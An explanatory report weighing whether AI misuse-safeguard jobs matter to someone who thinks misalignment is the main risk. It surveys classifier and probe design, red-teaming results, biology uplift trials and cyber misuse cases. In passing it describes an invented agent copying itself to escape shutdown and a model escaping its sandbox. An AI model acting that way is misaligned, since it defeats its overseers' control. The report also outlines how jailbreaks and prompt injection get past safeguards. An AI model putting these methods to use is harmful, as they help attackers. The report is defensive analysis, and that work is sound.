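# Whether misuse safeguard work matters if misalignment is the main AI risk

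## The jobs in question and why a misalignment pessimist might doubt them

AI companies employ people to stop customers from using their models for biological weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. Common names for this work include "safeguards" and "abuse investigation". In July 2026, a spokesperson for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that hundreds of its employees were assessing risks and fixing weaknesses, according to the Arabic-language news report *أنثروبيك" توظّف خبراء لمنع "كلود" من تقديم إرشادات لصنع الأسلحة* (Arab48, 2026).

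Suppose one of these companies offers a machine-learning engineer a job on such a team, building automated filters that block dangerous requests about biology or hacking. The engineer thinks AI systems will probably end up pursuing their own goals, with catastrophic results. A filter that keeps a would-be poisoner from getting instructions would not obviously prevent that, and it may help the company sell the models the engineer fears. But some people do want to poison others, and someone has to build the filter. People already in these jobs also face the question of whether the work is worth doing when they think about leaving, as do donors who might fund similar work outside the companies.

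Both worries can arise at one company in the same week. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a catalogue of how its models had been misused over the previous eight months. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that an employee had quit two days earlier, claiming that the company's models could cause human extinction by 2030.

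### Misuse, misalignment and the cases in between

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. According to ABC News' summary of the September catalogue, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. This is the company's account of its own success, and "could have led to" does not show how close anyone came to a weapon.

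An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In an invented example, a firm tells an AI agent (a model that can act, for instance by running code) to cut the firm's computing bill. The agent finds a message from an administrator who plans to shut it down on Friday, and it copies itself to an outside server, even though nobody involved meant any harm.

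Real incidents are harder to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that Anthropic once withheld a model when its most capable system escaped its sandbox (the closed-off environment used for testing) and emailed a researcher. If the testers had told the model to try to get out, the escape showed skill, but an unprompted escape would be much closer to what the engineer fears.

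Some cases fall under both definitions. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent working for somebody else reads and follows them, perhaps by sending its user's files to the attacker. This is misuse, because a person is deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. But the system is also acting on an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended, and its actions might look much the same to a monitor as if it had come up with the plan itself. This report counts prompt injection as misuse because a human attacker starts it.

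OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a job with a misuse title but mostly misalignment duties. The *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* joins the Intelligence and Investigations team, which looks for misuse of the company's products. But this investigator will examine the models themselves, looking for cases where they act with growing independence, persist when they should stop or work around obstacles. Candidates who sort jobs by title will therefore misclassify some of them.

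A misalignment pessimist, as the term is used here, thinks that misalignment is the largest AI risk and that it is likely to end in catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at, say, 2 percent may still rank it above every other AI risk, but expects the world to survive and can value a prevented attack in the ordinary way. The pessimist has to ask what preventing an attack is worth in a world that probably will not last.

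80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with large social effects, gives some support to ranking misalignment above misuse. It lists "loss of control" among its core problems and "catastrophic AI misuse" one tier down, among its emerging priorities. But it also lists engineered pandemics among its core problems, and a biology classifier exists to prevent those. So even by that ranking, it is unclear where the engineer's job offer belongs.

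### What people in these jobs do

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that works at every stage of a model's life: it writes usage policies, influences training, tests for harmful outputs, enforces the policies in real time and looks for new kinds of attack. Five kinds of job cover most of this work. Job postings list duties but rarely outputs, so the weekly outputs given below are inferred from the duties.

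The engineer has been offered a job as a classifier engineer. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests and answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. The work described in Anthropic's job posting *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* includes building classifiers, generating artificial examples to train them on, defending against prompt injection, and detecting harm that builds up over many exchanges, as in a coordinated cyberattack. The job pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A week's work might produce a new batch of training examples, a retrained classifier, and a comparison of its errors with the current version's.

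The errors are what make this difficult. In a 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the head of the company's Safeguards team wrote that the boundary between beneficial and risky content is thin, and that in cyber work it is extremely hard to tell legitimate security testing from an attack. A request to find the flaw in a piece of software can come from the person who means to fix it or from the person who means to exploit it. His team therefore combines the request, the answer and signals from the account, and its classifiers ran on every turn of every conversation with Claude Opus, at that time the model under the company's stricter protections. (Commenters under the post disputed whether people worried about misalignment should take these jobs at all.)

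A refusal-training researcher trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, without relying on an outside filter. The closest match among the postings is OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, at $380,000 to $500,000 plus equity. The methods OpenAI names include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and adversarial training, which exposes it to attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI also wants the model to stay helpful, since one that refuses every question about viruses is useless to a biology student. In a week, the researcher might run one training experiment and measure how often the new model complies with dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

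Threat investigators start with the people who misuse a model. Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* looks for customers who use Claude to write malicious software or run influence campaigns, tracks them through internal data and dark-web forums, and writes intelligence reports on their methods. The job pays $230,000 to $290,000, and emergencies can fall on weekends and holidays. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* does more engineering, building data pipelines and templates so that colleagues can handle more cases. That job includes on-call shifts and pays $158,400 to $425,000. In a week, an investigator might compile a file on one cluster of accounts, write a brief for senior staff, and identify a new abuse signal, meaning a pattern in the data that will help catch the next group sooner.

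Much of what automated systems flag goes to an account-enforcement analyst, who decides what happens to the customer. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) describes one such job, which pays $285,000 to $330,000. The analyst reviews flagged content and accounts, documents a decision on each, and escalates the strange or severe cases. The analyst also reports false alarms and other detection errors to the engineers, and tells the policy team where the rules have gaps. The cases come from systems built by software engineers. Another Anthropic posting describes an engineer who builds monitoring of the companies that buy access to its models, puts suspicious behaviour on a dashboard for analysts, and passes abuse patterns to researchers, who use them to train the next model to resist abuse.

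All of this work depends on biology, chemistry and cyber specialists who know what a dangerous answer looks like. In Anthropic's *Research Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem), ML Systems* role (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the specialist joins a team that builds classifiers and threat models, which are detailed accounts of how an attacker might proceed. With help from government laboratories and private firms, the team also measures uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model compared with other available tools. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* leads the engineers who work on the biology evaluations, datasets and classifiers. A specialist might spend a week writing a set of test questions with graded answers, or ruling on several dozen borderline requests that the classifier engineer will then use as training data.

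Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported that Anthropic was recruiting analysts of this kind in July 2026. According to Arab48, the jobs paid $200,000 to $250,000, and the company wanted people who knew fields such as biology and explosives and were good at thinking like an attacker. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* reports 32 openings for safety and security specialists, but that page is an AI-generated summary, so the figure may be unreliable.

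Some of the research teams alongside these jobs also work on misalignment. When Anthropic announced its Safeguards Research Team, it listed three subjects: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards), automated red teaming (using software to attack a model and find its weak points) and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". The team was to work closely with the larger Safeguards organisation, which builds and runs the protections on live products, and Anthropic expected this to help it spot early warning signs of misalignment. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* job is on a team responsible for both misuse and misalignment safeguards, and pays $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity.

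A remit states what a team intends to do, so an applicant would want to know how the team divides its hours in practice. Staff can also change, as when Mrinank Sharma, who led the Anthropic team when it began, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. NDTV called his post cryptic and reported that he cited conflicts of values. Commentators guessed that he meant compromises on safety.

### Two opposed answers

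Some people would tell the engineer to take the job because preventing harm is worthwhile whatever happens with misalignment. If a classifier keeps a group from making and releasing a pathogen, the people it would have killed survive, even if a misaligned system causes a catastrophe ten years later. The harm could also be very large. According to Arab48, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that biological attacks were the most worrying threat from AI, and warned that misuse could in the long run lead to attacks with millions of victims. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the head of Safeguards said he believed that his team, along with the company's alignment researchers, makes a real difference to the safety of the world. He had joined only weeks before and conceded that there might be "some honeymoon effect".

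Others would tell the engineer to stay away, because the work mainly makes it acceptable to sell dangerous models. On this view, a company whose newest model could help with a bioweapon has a problem that its managers, customers and governments can all see, and safeguards remove that problem while leaving misalignment where it was. The company then sells the model and puts the revenue into a more capable one. The companies' own job postings give this view some support. OpenAI's *Frontier Risk Mitigations* posting calls the mitigation of such risks "paramount to OpenAI's ability to continue deploying models safely". The manager in Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* posting gets the classifiers ready for each new model, on what the company calls aggressive timelines, and drives the "go/no-go calls" on launch day, so the job ties safeguards directly to release. We can't tell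 from a job posting how often the decision is "no", or whether the company would have launched anyway with weaker protections.

### What the decision turns on

The two camps can agree on every fact about what a classifier engineer does all week. They differ over the size, and in one case the sign, of a handful of quantities:

- **Direct benefit** is the misuse harm that safeguard work prevents, apart from any effect on misalignment.
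- **Reach** is the share of total misuse risk that one company's safeguards can affect. An attacker who uses a competitor's model is outside it.
- **Release effect** is the change that safeguards cause in when, whether and how widely a company releases a model.
- **Carry-over** is the part of safeguard work that also reduces risk from misaligned models.
- **The value of the next-best job** is what the same person would achieve elsewhere. For some candidates that might be a post such as the one in OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, on a team that studies how future systems could go wrong and builds demonstrations of it. For a malware investigator it might be a job at a bank.

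Reach does not enter the sum separately, because it sets a ceiling on the direct benefit: a company's safeguards cannot prevent more misuse than they can touch. The rest combine roughly as follows. The job is worth taking if

direct benefit + carry-over + release effect > value of the next-best job,

where the release effect is negative if safeguards bring forward a release that adds to the danger, and positive if they hold one back. Each term stands for the difference that one more person makes, which is far smaller than the value of the whole team. Each also has to be in the same unit, and for a misalignment pessimist that is awkward, since the direct benefit comes mostly in lives saved over the coming years and the other terms come largely in changes to the chance that humanity survives.

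## What the safeguards do and how well they work

If a customer asks Claude for help making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, Anthropic has several chances to stop the request or catch the person who sent it. Claude may refuse because of its training. If it doesn't, an automated check that uses little compute may flag the exchange. If a second check that uses more compute confirms the flag, a weaker model answers instead. Over the following weeks, software may also identify the account from its pattern of requests. The engineer with the job offer would work mainly on the two automated checks.

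This path combines safeguards from two models. Anthropic's researchers tested the pair of checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The handover to a weaker model is one of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which was the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available when it came out in June 2026.

### One request through the layers

Refusal training is the first safeguard, but on its own it is weak against people who know how to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other protection blocked only 14 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the model would probably have refused direct requests for something dangerous far more often.

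The second layer uses the model's internal state. As Claude reads a question and writes an answer, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe to give a score at every token (a word or part of a word). During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, even when a harmful answer opens with harmless sentences. They therefore gave the most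 weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which kept the probe from learning to treat harmless openings as harmful.

The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

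When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This classifier reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless by itself. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores (55 percent probe, 45 percent classifier) and blocks the answer if the result is too high. In the team's trial, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. The probe can be that sensitive because a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing time and the user never notices. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

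Many models refuse a request when a safeguard blocks it. When a question about hacking, biology or chemistry is blocked on Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead and the user is notified. At launch in June, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which lacks Fable 5's ability in the subject. A student with an innocent question still gets a decent answer. But the fallback only withholds Fable 5's extra ability, so Opus needs its own safeguards against helping people such as poisoners.

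### The test results

Anthropic trained the classifiers it described in 2025 on artificial examples. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and Claude generated large numbers of questions and answers of each kind. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Running the classifiers took 23.7 percent more computing power. Claude's refusal rate for ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000.

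The 4.4 percent comes from a fixed list of attacks, and real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also had people look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. In the first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding one, though it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, the system held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight test questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

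The contest was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live product it could have investigated the most persistent users and fixed the weaknesses they found. Still, 339 serious participants needed only about 3,700 hours in total to break the classifiers, which is not much work for a determined group.

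Cunningham and colleagues built the 2026 system in steps and tested each one. First they replaced the older pair of classifiers, which looked at questions and answers separately, with an "exchange classifier" that looks at both together. Next they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, and finally they replaced that first-stage classifier with the probe. The table gives their results. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

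| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The best-known figure in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is a 40-fold reduction in computing power, measured against the exchange classifier, which used the most of the four designs. Measured against the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper reports that the safeguards now add roughly 1 percent to computing power, down from 23.7 percent. This is still a very large reduction, and it probably matters more than anything else in the paper for whether companies will run such systems on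 all their traffic.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. The final system had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent in a month-long shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic in the background. The paper compares this with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but the team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of live queries. Both intermediate designs also refused fewer queries than the final one.

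Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 attempts would turn up three or four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The team had also replaced half the test questions and changed the reward scheme along the way, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

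A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. By that standard the single vulnerability might count as universal, and "none found" would then hold only under the stricter test of all eight questions. According to another footnote, no participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' failure to find one is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do.

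Even a successful attack can leave the attacker with a worse model. In tests on Claude Opus 4, one known attack lowered its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. The gap between the results suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers accuracy less.

The classifiers seem to have turned jailbreaking from an evening's work for a curious amateur into days of work for a skilled person. In the engineer's estimate of direct benefit, most of the protection is therefore against people with little skill or patience, since a state weapons programme could pay for days of skilled work.

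### False alarms and the safety margin

A block rate of 0.05 percent means 500 blocked requests in every million, and a rate of 0.38 percent would mean 3,800. Neither rate shows how many of the blocked requests were harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 requests in a million come from people who really want a weapon, and that the classifier catches 19 of them. At the lower rate, the other 481 blocked requests come from people who meant no harm. Because dangerous requests are so rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent ones, so an analyst cannot sensibly close an account over a single flag.

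False alarms also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A virologist using Claude may be blocked several times a day while someone planning holidays may never be, so an average over all traffic doesn't show how often scientists are blocked.

A classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" to mean the probably harmless requests that the company blocks to be surer of catching similar harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting many more false alarms. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly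 past the boundary may reach only material that isn't very dangerous.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The classifiers should block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block "high-risk dual use", which includes much of the routine work of professional security testers, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking. "Low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other available models can already find, falls largely inside the safety margin, so the classifiers block a large fraction of these requests but still allow many. The classifiers should allow ordinary debugging and other benign work, though they block some of it.

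The margin was wider still for biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including questions about lab results and schoolwork. In August 2026 it announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses, asking experts for comments, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. This is roughly the work the engineer would be doing. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so working biologists cannot yet use the model for much of their research.

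At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, or fewer than 50,000 in a million. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 500 blocked requests in a million above, because a session can contain many requests and counts if even one is flagged. If every session held 20 requests and each affected session had one flag (both numbers are invented), 5 percent of sessions would be 0.25 percent of requests, or 2,500 in a million. Anthropic's figure also covers all the classifiers on the model, including one for "distillation", the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model.

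Developers can also strengthen safeguards after launch. While Fable 5 was off the market in June over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also caused more false alarms in routine coding.

### What the tests cannot show

A red-teaming result covers only the attacks that people tried. Nobody can sample from the attacks that people will invent next year, so "1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" can't be converted into a probability that none exists. Anthropic thinks that preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough to find that it can detect an attacker before the damage spreads. Cunningham and colleagues report that ordinary infrastructure bugs sometimes had the same effect as a jailbreak, and improving the classifier would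 not have fixed those bugs.

Long tasks are harder to test than single questions because an AI agent may work for hours, and its individual steps may look like normal programming. Fable 5 complied with none of one outside partner's harmful single-question cyber requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. In another test, Anthropic let an automated attacker keep trying over 400 turns, but it concedes that most of the tasks were simple and unrepresentative of real use. Anthropic also reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreaks on long agentic tasks "so far", though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already made progress towards one in a brief first session. That progress seems to be the most informative result, since a model like Fable 5 would add most to an attacker's abilities on long tasks.

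Anthropic has made a similar criticism of safety testing in general. According to Business Standard, the company warned in a paper it published on 13 November 2026 against relying on single prompts and refusal rates, because a model may refuse at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic recommended having one model play the user through a whole conversation and failing the tested model if it gives an unacceptable answer at any point.

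Most of this evidence also comes from the company that sells the product. In the classifier tests, Anthropic wrote the questions, paid the attackers, set the pass mark and used language models to grade the answers. Under that pass mark, an answer with 45 percent of the detail that an unprotected model gives counts as a successful defence, whether or not that is enough to hurt someone. Automated graders also make mistakes. The grader in the 2025 public demonstration declined to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and about 10 percent for one of the questions, though Anthropic calculated that regrading would have changed only 0.26 percent of outcomes.

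The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though that verdict appears in Anthropic's own announcement. Anthropic also published the broken demonstration and the experts' jailbreaks, which counts in its favour because a firm interested only in looking safe would have left them out.

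Even outside testers would need an agreed way to say how bad a given jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
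- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. The exception is a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools, which gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but a jailbreak's rating can fall because other available tools have become more dangerous.

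### Watching accounts over time

Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that someone with a company's stolen access key can send requests that look like the company's normal work. Sophisticated attackers may also divide a job among several accounts. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers split tasks among multiple AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An investigator or a program needs a record of earlier traffic to connect such events.

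Many business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept no record. In March 2026, staff finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve the safeguards, according to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. With Fable 5's launch in June, the company began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company also acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success". Banks, law firms and hospitals often cannot let an outside company store their data.

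Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the compromise that opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026, still requires customers to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but in their own cloud storage and under encryption keys they hold. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials and, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), AI agents that go beyond what their user intended. When the software finds something, it opens a "Safety Case", a file that lists the type of harm and the transcripts concerned. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert, but it cannot read the prompts or answers. Customers outside the enterprise programme who use these models remain under the June policy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic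 Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

The arrangement probably works well against credential theft, since the customer is the victim and wants to stop the thief. It looks weaker when the problem is inside the customer's organisation, because the people investigating may have reasons to overlook it. Anthropic's threat investigators also lose the transcripts they would normally use to learn how an attacker works. According to Abdullahi, a security team should plan to respond within seven days, which is slow when an agent can do serious damage in an afternoon. The beta also leaves out some traffic, including batch results, uploaded files and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents.

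There is less evidence for this layer than for the classifiers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why monitoring has to cover many sessions and quotes a long list of satisfied clients, but it gives no figures for how much misuse the scans catch or how often they raise false alarms. It also does not specify how far back each scan goes, which determines how slow an operation the scan could detect.

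## How much misuse harm there is to prevent

A filter on Claude can prevent only the harm that Claude would otherwise have added. Blocking a request prevents no harm if a poisoner would have found the same instructions in a library, or if a gang would have broken into the same company with its old tools. The engineer therefore needs to know how much the models add to an attacker's abilities, how often people try, and how much damage they do when they succeed. Cyberattacks using Claude have harmed people, though Anthropic gives no total for their losses. In biology, the evidence comes from experiments with volunteers and a few worrying customers, but Anthropic's published cases include no attack.

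### Novices in the laboratory

The usual biological threat model starts with someone who wants to cause an epidemic but lacks the training. An AI model could explain the steps, find mistakes in a plan and suggest what to do when an experiment fails. The person would still have to obtain materials, keep cells alive, produce a working virus by hand and release it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory part. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, four hours a day, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry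 genes into cells. Nobody taught participants the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. People with models also generally got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

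Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

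That planned comparison was weak too. The team had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the models gave no help, but it is evidence against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn most novices into virologists in a summer.

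The participants' accounts suggest why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, and a novice was unlikely to notice the error. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photo of their work for advice.

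The trial also bears on the engineer's job because the models ran without safety classifiers. The 1.4-fold figure therefore estimates how much novices could gain from mid-2025 models if nobody had built those classifiers. A real attacker would face further obstacles, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. But the attacker might also have more than eight weeks, or a partner with some training.

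### Novices at a computer

The effect was much larger on work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices hard problems in virology and molecular biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who used models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

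The comparison with experts probably overstates how well the novices did, because the novices had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were also small. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice tests, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did a single coding task. Even so, the effect is too large to attribute to chance. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so a more skilful user could have gained more.

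Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Only 11 percent used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had given stricter safeguards, so this result mostly concerns models with weaker safeguards.

The two studies' results are consistent if getting good advice is easier than doing the lab work needed to make a pathogen. Models raised novices' scores about fourfold on written tasks and perhaps 1.4-fold in the lab, where people also need manual skill and the ability to recognize failing cells. Neither study tested people who already have those skills but lack a plan, and they might gain more from a model than either group of novices did.

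### What newer models change

Both studies used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic has made stronger claims about its later ones. Hindustan Times quotes the company's August 2026 statement that Fable 5 can "outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks". But a model's test score is a poor guide to what a novice will manage with its help. Models could already beat experts on some tests in 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite one that outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet Hong's novices still struggled with models of that generation.

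A later statement is more informative because it concerns sophisticated users. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September catalogue of misuse, Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help such users do dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for today's models. This doesn't show that today's models do give such help, and Anthropic describes its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

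Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so 1.4 is best treated as a rough estimate for novices with old models. The figure for current models without safeguards is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

### Who has tried it in biology

The customers in the five biology cases in Anthropic's catalogue were working scientists, not novices, and several had links to state or military institutions. None of the cases involves a known plan to hurt anyone, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The company was concerned because they had hidden where they were and their research could help develop either a vaccine or a weapon.

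News coverage focused on the case where the safeguards worked best. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request, and in May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind it. According to Anthropic, the operator of the platform that relayed the request returned within days. The operator also set the platform to send refused biology questions to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the write-ups.

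In another case, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models instead. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help. Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus. The last two cases involved redesigning toxins, and the work went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had built its classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction.

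In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who directs the organisation's biological programmes, argues that people should neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them. That seems right. He is also encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts, but in at least three of the five cases, Claude had done substantial work before anyone closed the account.

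The catalogue also gives some idea of how common such work is. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. There is therefore no demonstrated harm from biological misuse of Claude so far. Anthropic has shown that capable people with suspicious affiliations want its models, which is one ingredient of a biological attack.

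### Break-ins with real victims

The cyber threat model is less speculative. An attacker looks for weak points in an organisation's systems, gets in, steals passwords, moves to more valuable machines and copies the data. AI agents can now do much of this while a person chooses the targets and reviews the results.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers split the operation into tasks that looked harmless individually and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts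 as it found them and notifying victims.

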